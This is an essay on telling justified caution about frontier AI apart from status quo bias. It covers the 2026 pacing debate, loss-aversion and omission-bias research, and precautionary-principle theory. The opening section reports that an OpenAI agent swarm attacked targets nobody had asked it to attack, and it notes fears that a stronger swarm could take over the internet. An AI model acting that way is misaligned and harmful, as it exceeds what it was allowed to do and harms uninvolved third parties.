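# Telling justified precaution apart from status quo bias in AI safety reasoning

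## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since at least 2023, researchers, campaigners and some of the people who build these models have proposed halting their development, slowing it, or releasing each model only if it passes safety checks. They usually argue that advanced AI could do irreversible harm. Opponents answer that the technology could bring cures and wealth, that people suffer while they wait for them, and sometimes that the wish to wait is just fear of change. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an irrational preference for the way things are. The bias is well studied, which makes the accusation plausible, but judging whether it is true of a particular proposal requires definitions and a set of tests.

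In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, a rival company, had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

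Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued the opposite at a conference a few days later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reported Huang's view that companies should stop and fix any product they find unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Huang called having to choose between speed and safety "a false choice".

Some critics of AI safety accuse their opponents of fearing change, and compare the worry about AI to earlier public suspicion of nuclear power and genetic engineering. Huang, another critic, did not accuse Amodei of this.

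### What separates caution from bias

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a philosophy paper about the genetic enhancement of intelligence, defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. The preference has to be a mistake, and the mistake has to come from favoring the option because it is the existing one. Someone who keeps an old car because it runs well prefers the status quo but makes no error. An investor shows status quo bias if they prefer their current portfolio merely because they already hold it, when switching would cost almost nothing.

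A preference for delaying AI is justified if the reasons for it would still favour delay to someone who did not know which option was the status quo. Such reasons concern how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, what people would do with the extra time, and what they would give up by waiting. The preference is biased to the extent that it goes beyond what those reasons support. A preference can therefore be partly justified and partly biased. For example, a person might have good grounds for a six-month delay but want three years because the present feels safe.

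In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Status quo bias alone would have favoured a slowdown in 2023 as well, so the change of mind is a small piece of evidence that Amodei's current view has another basis, provided that Amodei's account of the reasoning is accurate.

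### Errors and reasonable preferences

People often use "status quo bias" loosely for several attitudes that have different causes and deserve different verdicts.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The baseline is the state or course of events from which someone measures gains and losses. Bostrom and Ord recount that credit card companies lobbied to have shops describe the gap between the cash price and the card price as a discount for cash, because customers would mind a surcharge more than a missed discount. The gap is the same either way, so a shopper who changes behaviour with the label is making an error. But loss aversion is not always an error. A person who has grown fond of a mug and refuses to swap it for an equally expensive bar of chocolate may simply like the mug. Bostrom and Ord accept this for private choices but not for ethical ones,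 which require judging what would be good overall, regardless of the judge's own fondness for the present. Other people's distress at a change still counts as one of its consequences. AI policy choices are mostly ethical ones.

Omission bias means preferring a harm that results from not acting to a smaller harm that results from acting. A parent shows it by refusing a vaccine that kills one child in a million when the disease kills ten in a million. If only the consequences matter, this is a mistake. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and on their view the parent's reluctance has some justification. This defence seems weaker for an official who chooses policy for a whole population and is accountable for the deaths either way.

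Ordinary risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a gamble with the same average result. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so someone who picks the first is risk averse. This attitude is plainly reasonable with money, since a second million improves a life less than the first, but more debatable with lives, since the four-hundredth person saved matters as much as the first. A person can still defend it as a stable attitude to risk, and it becomes suspect only if their choice changes when someone describes the same programmes by the number who die.

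Aversion to unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion, is the most contested of these attitudes. It is perhaps also the most relevant to AI, since superintelligent machines have no track record from which to calculate a risk. In the standard illustration, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins the prize. This implies that they put the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn below one half, and the chance of drawing black below one half too. The two chances must add up to one, so no single probability fits both choices. Some decision theorists conclude that the preference is irrational, while others conclude that a single probability is the wrong way to represent what someone knows about the unknown urn, and that avoiding that urn is sensible.

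Neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion inherently favours the present. Someone who strongly dislikes unknown probabilities might want to stop AI development, or might be more afraid of a future without the medicines AI could help find.

### Pauses, gates and two ways to be wrong

The proposals also differ in whether they call for a pause or a gate. A pause halts the training or development of AI systems, for a fixed term or until some condition holds. A gate allows a developer to train, use or release a model only after the model meets stated safety conditions. A gate is supposed to stop only the models that fail its conditions, while a pause also stops models that would pass. A gate with conditions that no model can meet is in effect a pause.

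In September, Amodei called for pacing, a slower rate of improvement, and said that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". People who are worried about AI disagree about whether to pace or pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and quotes Amodei's opinion that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Gates have wider support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Huang's advice to stop and fix an unsafe product is also a gate, one that the company applies to itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took the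 same position and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, pointed out that Meta had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone outside the company should set and enforce the conditions.

Treating these proposals as one can lead to criticism that doesn't apply to the proposal it is aimed at. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours solutions that balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". That is an objection to a pause. It would count against pacing or a gate only with a further argument that these would also stop innovation or slow it too much.

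Any such rule can lead to two kinds of error. Needless restriction (a false positive) means blocking or delaying a technology that would have done more good than harm, such as a safe model that would have helped doctors. Harm let through (a false negative) means allowing a technology that does more harm than good, such as a model that criminals then use to disable hospitals. For a given quality of evidence, a stricter rule lets less harm through but causes more needless restriction.

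At least some supporters of a slowdown accept that it has drawbacks. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, as saying that measures such as monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs" and that pacing will be worth them. Amodei thinks less would be lost than it seems. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said at the conference where Huang spoke that even under a freeze, companies would be using only 5% or 10% of the value the technology could already provide. That may well hold for office software, but it is less reassuring for a patient whose disease only a stronger model could help to cure.

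Two opposed families of rules respond to these errors. The precautionary principle covers rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has established a harm scientifically. The proactionary principle is the counterproposal that governments should count the lost benefits of restricting a technology and treat the freedom to innovate as the default. Excessive caution can also arise without individual bias. Institutional conservatism is an organisation's tendency to restrict too much because people blame it for the harms it allows but seldom for the benefits it delays, so even staff who see the evidence clearly may have good personal reasons to say no.

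### Biased origins and true beliefs

A slowdown might be a good idea even if a critic could show that people support it because they feel uneasy about anything new. Similarly, hypochondriacs sometimes fall ill, and a doctor who refused to examine one would be misjudging the evidence.

Learning that a feeling of unease comes from status quo bias should change a conclusion only as much as the conclusion relied on that feeling. Suppose someone puts the chance that a new technology is dangerous at 10% and then notices a strong sense of unease about it. If people feel such unease about 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of safe ones (the numbers are invented), the unease triples the odds of danger from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises to 25%. If status quo bias instead makes people uneasy about 90% of both kinds, the unease carries no information, and the probability should go back to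 10%. It should not go to zero, because learning that the unease is uninformative is not evidence that the technology is safe.

An argument is different, because anyone can check its premises without relying on the instincts of the person who offers it. We can use records or measurements to check whether AI progress has sped up since the summer and whether AI agents attacked systems they had no instructions to attack. Proof that Amodei dislikes change would not affect either answer. His forecast about the next 6 to 12 months is more vulnerable to bias, because it depends on judgment as well as records. Bostrom and Ord observe that forecasts of how a large change will turn out always rest partly on intuition, which is what a bias distorts.

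In Quiroz-Gutierrez's report, Zuckerberg argues for the other camp that customers will not use agents that disobey them, so companies have a strong incentive to build agents that behave. One can also assess this argument without asking whether he is an optimist by temperament. It is fairly persuasive about harms to the customer but much less so about harms to others, such as the outsiders the OpenAI agents attacked.

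Self-interest should be handled similarly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and would benefit from its own proposals. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would be slowing down. These interests are good reasons to check most of what either chief executive says, but they do not show which of the two is right. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere and concludes only that the industry should not be designing its own regulation.

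### Two meanings of "the status quo"

In the debate about enhancing intelligence, it was fairly clear who was defending the status quo. Bostrom and Ord suspected opponents of enhancement of a bias towards the present, and noted that these opponents could accuse supporters of a bias towards the new. In the AI debate it is less clear, because both sides can be accused of favouring the status quo.

"Status quo" can mean the present state, a world without superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field), or the present course, in which companies develop AI quickly and under few rules. Amodei defends the status quo in the first sense and Huang in the second. In Huamani's account, Huang said that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws are necessary. Karpf also uses the second sense when he calls the race between a few unencumbered companies "the current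 status quo". This distinction is an inference from how people in this dispute argue, not a finding from the research on bias.

The choice between the meanings changes which way the biases push. Suppose a cure will arrive in 2032 on the present course, and a slowdown would delay it to 2034. Compared with the present state, the slowdown postpones a gain, but compared with the present course, it takes two years of treatment away from patients who were going to have it. Loss aversion therefore makes the same delay seem worse when the baseline is the present course. The baseline also affects how people see the risk. If fast development carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and slow development 3%, someone who starts from today's world sees two sizes of loss. Someone who starts from the present course sees slow development as a safety gain of two percentage points, which is easier to give up.

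Omission bias can also favor either pausing or continuing AI development. A legislator has to act to pause development, while an engineer deciding whether to start a training run has to act to continue it. A reluctance to cause harm by acting could therefore make the legislator too permissive and the engineer too cautious.

The remedy is to compare the full results of each policy, including lives, cures and disasters, rather than measure from either baseline. Anyone who accuses an opponent of clinging to the status quo should also specify which status quo they mean.

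### The six tests

The tests below are for judging a proposal to restrict AI or an argument for speeding it up. They are listed in order of use, since there is little point in reversing or weighing a claim before stating it clearly.

1. State the claim: write down the harm, the evidence for it, the action proposed and the conditions for lifting it, precisely enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong.
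2. Reverse it: apply the reversal test, which means asking a person who rejects a change in one direction whether the opposite change would be good and, if not, why the present value is best.
3. Weigh both kinds of error: estimate the probability and the cost of needless restriction and of harm let through, including how far anyone could repair each.
4. Ask what waiting buys: find out whether the delay will produce knowledge or safety, and whether it has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.
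5. Compare the claim with the historical record: look at earlier technologies that people restricted or let through, and at how those decisions turned out.
6. Examine who decides: identify which error the decision-makers would take the blame for, and what they stand to gain from each answer.

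## How loss aversion and status quo bias affect judgments of new technology

On average, people favor an option more because it is the existing one, even when an experimenter picked it at random. Most of the evidence comes from choices about investments, mugs and vaccines, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

### Experiments with an assigned status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question asked students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among four investments: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Each student saw only one version of the question. Some read that the inheritance was in cash, while others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments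 and that the taxes and commissions on switching were insignificant.

When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47% of students (9 of 19) chose to keep it there. Only 32% chose the bonds when no investment was in place, and 21% when the money was in something else. These groups were small. All four investments were chosen more often when the money was already in them than when it was elsewhere, but the difference was significant at the usual 5% level only for municipal bonds. Across all the questions, 31 of 54 such comparisons were significant at a looser 10% level, where chance alone would produce about five.

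Samuelson and Zeckhauser then pooled the answers into a rule of thumb. If a share N of people choose an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N when another option is. An even split between two options becomes roughly 59 to 41 in favor of the status quo. Making an option the status quo raises its share from 10% to 25%, but only from 90% to 92%. If this carries over to AI policy, status quo bias should affect people with weak opinions much more than people with settled ones.

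In another question, closer to policymaking, students played a water commissioner who had to divide a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. A 200,000 acre-foot increase in the old allocation thus raised their average answer by 47,000, about a quarter as much. Some of this effect may have been reasonable, since a predecessor's decision is a clue to what the town needs.

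The original experiments were too small to be very reliable. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) calculated that those experiments had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. They registered their plans in advance and put four of the original questions to Americans recruited online, 311 in one round and 316 in another. The bias reappeared for the investments, for a choice of college jobs and, most strongly, for a highway safety budget. It mostly did not appear when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered.

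Some of what the experiments measure could be sensible caution rather than bias. Unlike changing the colour of a car on order, which is free and predictable, moving to a job at another college means leaving friends for a workplace that might turn out to be worse. Participants may have considered these drawbacks although the question did not mention them. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because participants were told in the investment question that switching was practically free. But it seriously complicates applying the results to AI, where the change might be impossible to undo and nobody knows how it will turn out.

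People also favour a status quo they have lived with. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe the survey in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. Two groups of Californian customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% wanted the other group's service at a 30% discount. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% would pay 30% more for the better service.

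Differences in income and electricity use were too small to explain this. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the second group might have learned to cope with power cuts, and would then have had less to gain from an upgrade. People adapt to technologies in the same way, so a survey of satisfied users or satisfied abstainers is weak evidence about what would be best for them in the long run.

### The size of loss aversion

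The standard explanation for these results is loss aversion. Kahneman and colleagues gave coffee mugs to some of 77 students and asked how much they would sell them for. The median was $7.12. Students without a mug chose at each price between receiving a mug and receiving the money, and their median was $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but only the owners would be giving something up. In a similar experiment with pens, owners were more than twice as likely as other students to choose a pen over chocolate, yet they did not rate the pens as more attractive. This suggests that people can be reluctant to give something up even when they don't think it is especially good.

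Economists express loss aversion as a coefficient, usually written λ. If a gain of some amount is worth v to a person, a loss of the same amount is worth −λv, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. For small sums, a person with a λ of 2 would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $200.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A few high estimates pull the mean up. In the 2021 working paper, the median was 1.69, and about 94% of estimates were above 1. The working paper also describes two smaller meta-analyses with lower averages. One, on consumers' choice of brands, found 1.49, or 1.73 after adjustments. The other reanalysed the raw data behind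 19 estimates from gambling experiments with a single model and found 1.31. The most often cited figure, 2.25, is higher than any of these averages and came from 25 graduate students.

Students may also be unusually loss averse. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) offered gambles with real money to 3,000 people in three representative US surveys. They found that about half of the population is loss tolerant, meaning willing to take bets that include a possible loss and are unfavourable on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and laboratory volunteers, had classed 70% to 90% of participants as loss averse. An average loss aversion near 2 is therefore a poor guide to how any one person will behave.

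### Loss aversion or inertia

Some psychologists doubt that loss aversion explains why people stick with the status quo. In Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, the marketing researcher David Gal recalls that participants in mug experiments mostly seemed not to care about the mugs. In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) argues that people leave things alone unless they have a reason to act. Their preferences are often vague, so they may have no clear preference between a mug and $5, in which case they keep whichever they already have. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and to say whether they would swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% chose to keep their coin, although trading one quarter for another involves no loss.

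Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, describes one of their more convincing experiments, in which they gave people either a pen or a chocolate bar. When asked whether they would like to exchange it, people tended to keep what they had. When everyone had to choose actively between keeping and swapping, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with.

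Collins thinks this is good but inconclusive evidence for inertia, because being made to choose might stop people from thinking of the first item as theirs. Collins finds the quarters less convincing, since even a trivial swap takes some effort, and in other research people traded identical goods when paid a nickel to do so.

Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, also disputed some of Gal and Rucker's evidence. Many people turn down a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100, and vague preferences don't easily explain why they refuse such a favorable bet. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, tested 17,720 people in five samples and found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, though less of it among people who knew more. Two years later, Zeif and Yechiam got the same result with the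 same method. However, they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies of 2,001 people that presented gains and losses symmetrically, according to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

Loss aversion is probably real for large stakes but doubtful for small ones, and inertia explains much of what researchers used to attribute to it. The difference matters for AI because loss aversion can work for or against a pause, depending on the baseline, while inertia favours whatever happens if nobody acts. In a country with few rules on AI, that means letting companies continue to develop it.

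### Vaccines, cars and other inventions

Deciding whether to vaccinate is a closer parallel to AI policy than keeping a mug, because a vaccine is a technology that prevents some deaths and may cause others. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment the two researchers published in 1990. Participants imagined that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. They gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set a limit well below 9. The average limit in this group was about 5, and some would accept no risk.

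A survey of parents had a similar result. Parents who objected to the DPT vaccine (against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus) would accept an average of only 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from an imaginary flu vaccine, according to MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015). Answers to the puzzle therefore had some connection with behaviour outside the laboratory, although parents who distrust vaccines may also have doubted the numbers in the question.

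The reluctance shrank sharply when Baron and Ritov told people that the children the vaccine would kill were the same children who would otherwise have died of flu. This suggests that many participants objected to creating new victims. On some moral views that is a legitimate concern, and it also applies to AI, because most of the people an AI disaster would kill are not the patients AI might cure.

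An aversion to acting is hard to tell apart from an attachment to the present, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992 by describing cases in which people had to act to preserve the status quo. Participants then preferred to let it change. Schweitzer found that both tendencies operate independently, and so did Baron and Ritov in 1994. People seem to favour the status quo largely, but not entirely, because it lets them avoid acting.

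Missing information makes people even warier. Ritov, Baron and Sunstein (2012), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, report that participants were even less willing to vaccinate when told that the vaccine endangered only a certain group of children and that no test was available to identify them. The overall chance of death was the same, so the missing test gave participants no new reason to refuse. With AI, unknowns such as whether a future model will obey its operators often do bear on the size of the risk, so the extra wariness may be justified.

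The psychologists Adam Smiley and Matthew Fisher found that people tend to rate a technology more favourably if it already existed when they were born. This preference could be partly reasonable, because people abandon many bad inventions, and those still in use have been tested for a long time. But a person's year of birth has no bearing on whether a technology is good, so a preference that depends on it is a reason to suspect bias.

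Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people want self-driving cars to be extremely safe before they will use one, partly because they distrust algorithms and partly because most people think they drive better than average. To them, a car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. This second reason is overconfidence, which has little to do with status quo bias. If regulators adopted the same standard, they would keep out cars that could already save lives.

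Knowing more about a subject seems to reduce loss aversion, but only about that subject. Mrkva and colleagues found that car buyers who knew more about fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy, but no less loss averse about comfort. By analogy, an engineer's expertise in training AI models might not protect them from bias about how those models will affect society.

### Biases in favour of going ahead

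The status quo can also be a project already under way. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to lease aircraft for a regional airline in each of two years, with no cost for changing the fleet in between. Of 28 students who received a good forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, 64% began with the large fleet, and nearly four in five of those kept it when the forecast turned bad. Comparing them with students who received the forecasts in the opposite order showed that the first decision influenced the second more than it should have. An AI company that has hired and built for rapid growth is in a similar position, but it has also spent real money. The sunk cost fallacy, carrying on because of what one has already spent, would presumably make it even more reluctant to change course.

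Some people also like risk. The loss-tolerant half of Chapman and colleagues' sample were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered financial shocks, and they tended to hold a larger share of their savings in stocks. Collins reports that when Gal and Rucker let people divide money between a safe return of 3% and a gamble with an average return of zero, 80% put at least some of it into the gamble. Founders of technology companies are probably more loss tolerant than other people, though this is a guess. If so, they may accept risks for everyone that most of the people affected would refuse.

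A loss-tolerant gambler knows the odds and bets anyway, whereas an optimist gets the odds wrong. The drivers who overrate their own skill are optimists, and their optimism makes them demand too much of a new technology. A developer who overrates their own safety work would demand too little of it.

Financial interest could distort judgment more than any of these. A person with shares in an AI company stands to profit from some answers more than others. The classic experiments cannot measure this effect, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser paid their students nothing and no student stood to profit from a particular answer.

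### From group averages to one expert's argument

Most people who chose the status quo in these experiments probably did not do so because of bias. By Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule of thumb, if two options would otherwise split people evenly, about 59 in 100 choose the one labelled the status quo. Around 50 of those 59 would have chosen it anyway, assuming that the label only attracts people and never puts them off. So if an expert argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that companies should slow down, a critic has little reason to attribute that view to status quo bias merely because it favours the present.

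The experimenters could detect the bias only because they offered different people the same options under different labels. Slowing AI down and speeding it up have different consequences, and no one can observe what the same expert would have concluded if slow development had been the radical proposal. An average from gambles over a few hundred dollars is also not evidence about how AI systems behave.

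Experts should not feel immune either. After the experiments, Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the bias to their students, who readily accepted that it had affected the group, though most were slightly sceptical that it had affected them personally.

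## Stating a precautionary claim precisely enough to test it

By 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the precautionary principle, but their requirements differed greatly. The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, contains a mild version. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and says that whoever proposes the activity "should bear the burden of proof".

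Under the Rio version, a government could not reject a cheap AI safety test merely because nobody has proved that models are dangerous. The Wingspread version would require developers to show that a model is safe. How strict that requirement is depends on what evidence would be enough. If developers had to prove that a catastrophe was impossible, no model would pass.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak form a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers critics who make a similar demand about AI, that governments disregard catastrophic risks because nobody can quantify them. The weak form rules out that argument,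 but it doesn't tell a government what to do instead.

### Why the strong form forbids everything

Sunstein mainly criticizes a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation also creates risks of this kind, so the rule forbids both regulating and not regulating, as well as everything in between.

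In 2001, for example, the US government was considering whether to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The cut might have saved between 5 and 112 lives a year and would have cost more than $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells containing far more arsenic. By one disputed estimate, every $7.25 million spent on regulation also leads to one death, because the spending makes people poorer. At that rate, the new standard would have caused about 28 deaths a year. A rule against any plausible risk of death would forbid both the old standard and the new one, so choosing between them requires comparing the numbers.

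Some defenders of the principle reply that the harms of a technology should count for more than the harms of going without it, because doing harm is worse than allowing it. Steel (2014) defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* but rejects this argument, because a government that enacts a regulation is also acting. Another argument is that a precaution is always against one particular danger. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is guarding against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a serious and plausible side effect when deciding what doctors should prescribe.

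Sunstein argues that the strong form seems to many people to give guidance only because they overlook some of the risks. One of the five causes he describes is loss aversion, which makes the harm from a new technology more noticeable than the benefits people would miss without it. Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human meddling, although only 25 of England's 1,265 annual cancer deaths from ionising radiation came from man-made sources. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and lose interest as the memory fades. They also tend to neglect probability when an outcome is frightening enough.

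Sunstein calls the fifth cause "system neglect", a failure to consider the side effects of regulation. For example, strict European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some foods, were expected to prevent one death a year in the European Union. World Bank economists projected that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%.

Most of these could affect judgments about AI. Films have made a robot uprising easy to imagine, while nobody can picture the particular patient a delayed medicine would have saved. Availability can also make people complacent, since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe for them to remember. But these explain why a vague rule appeals to people, and they are a weak objection to a claim that already lists the risks on both sides.

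### The trouble with trade-offs

An obvious repair is to let large benefits outweigh small risks of catastrophe. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that a precautionary rule of this kind contradicts itself. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, strengthened the argument so that it needs little more than three assumptions:

1. If two policies could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one policy is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other policy is better.
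2. A large enough benefit can make up for some small increase in the chance of catastrophe.
3. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Suppose a policy carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and an extra percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely". A policy with a 1.1% chance and much better medicine could be at least as good, and one with a 1.2% chance and even better medicine could be at least as good as that. After ten such steps, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Each policy is at least as good as the one before, so the last should be at least as good as the first. But the precautionary rule ranks the last policy as worse, because its chance of catastrophe is one percentage point higher. We therefore have to give up at least one of the assumptions. The actual proof doesn't use percentages, and requires only that people can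 judge some outcomes to be more likely than others.

Steel objected to Peterson's original version, in which the benefit had to offset the added risk exactly. Someone who can only sort evidence into rough categories such as "some" and "strong" can't find that exact point. Stefánsson's version avoids the objection because the benefit only has to be big enough. Stefánsson also thinks most people already accept such trade-offs, supporting AI research despite warnings of existential risk because they want fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

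Another repair is to set a threshold and ignore any chance of catastrophe below it. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the verdict depend on how regulators divide up their decisions. In Stefánsson's example, a regulator assesses farm chemicals one at a time and finds each acceptable, but would have found the whole set unacceptable. Similarly, if the threshold for AI models were 1% and each of twenty models carried an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, every model would pass, yet the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 2%. A threshold for AI should therefore limit the total risk over some period as well as the risk from each model.

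Defenders of the principle replied that these proofs miss the cases it is meant for, in which people cannot compare many of the likelihoods or cannot rank goods as different as money and lives. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved that the conflict remains even in those cases. Stewart allows for outcomes that nobody can compare and does not assume transitivity (the third assumption above). The proof requires only a strict rule that an option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is never acceptable when a safer one is available, and one pair of options in which the riskier is acceptable.

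These two assumptions are nearly opposites, so the contradiction is no surprise. The theorem is still useful because it shows that anyone who holds the strict rule has to refuse every substantial increase in catastrophic risk, whatever the benefit. Someone might accept that when the catastrophe is human extinction, though Stefánsson finds such absolutism too implausible to discuss seriously. Neither proof covers complete ignorance, where nobody can say which option makes a catastrophe more likely. But in that situation the rule would also give no reason to prefer stopping AI to continuing.

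### Steel's repair

Steel breaks a precautionary claim into three adjustable parts. The harm condition specifies how bad the possible outcome must be, the knowledge condition specifies how much evidence there must be for it, and the remedy is what someone should do when both conditions hold. One version of the principle is "ban anything that might do irreversible harm." Another, which leads to very different policies, is "replace anything that some scientific evidence links to irreversible harm, if there is a feasible substitute."

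Consistency is one of two requirements that limit the choice of version. The version of the precautionary principle used to justify a remedy must not also recommend against that remedy. Steel illustrates this with the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war in those circumstances, the principle cannot justify one. Presumably, a standard of evidence low enough to make the suspected weapons a reason for war would also make the war's likely harm a reason against it. Demanding more evidence does not guarantee consistency, because the remedy's side effects may meet the higher standard too.

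Efficiency means preferring the cheapest of the consistent remedies. The comparison must include only remedies that deal adequately with the threat, or the rule would always favor doing almost nothing. Steel also wants the strength of the remedy to match the severity and plausibility of the threat, and he warns against cost comparisons that turn uncertainty into a reason for endless delay. Sunstein suggests a similar scale for the weak form, in which weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls.

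### When the worst case should decide

Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that this is reasonable under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice. People must have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome must be unacceptable, and they must care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk the bullet for another $50.

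Sunstein objects in a later paper, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, that such cases are too easy, and Steel makes the same objection. People hardly need a principle to tell them to remove a possible catastrophe if they can do it by giving up almost nothing. Preventing the worst outcomes of AI would mean giving up large gains in health, safety and wealth, so Gardiner's condition about gains fails. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met his conditions, but Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date, which is a reason to be careful about declaring that AI meets them.

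Sunstein still defends worst-case reasoning in a looser form, which he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. It makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst outcome doesn't cost too much. Without the limit on cost, a society facing many possible catastrophes might spend everything on preventing one and have nothing left for a slightly less terrible hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

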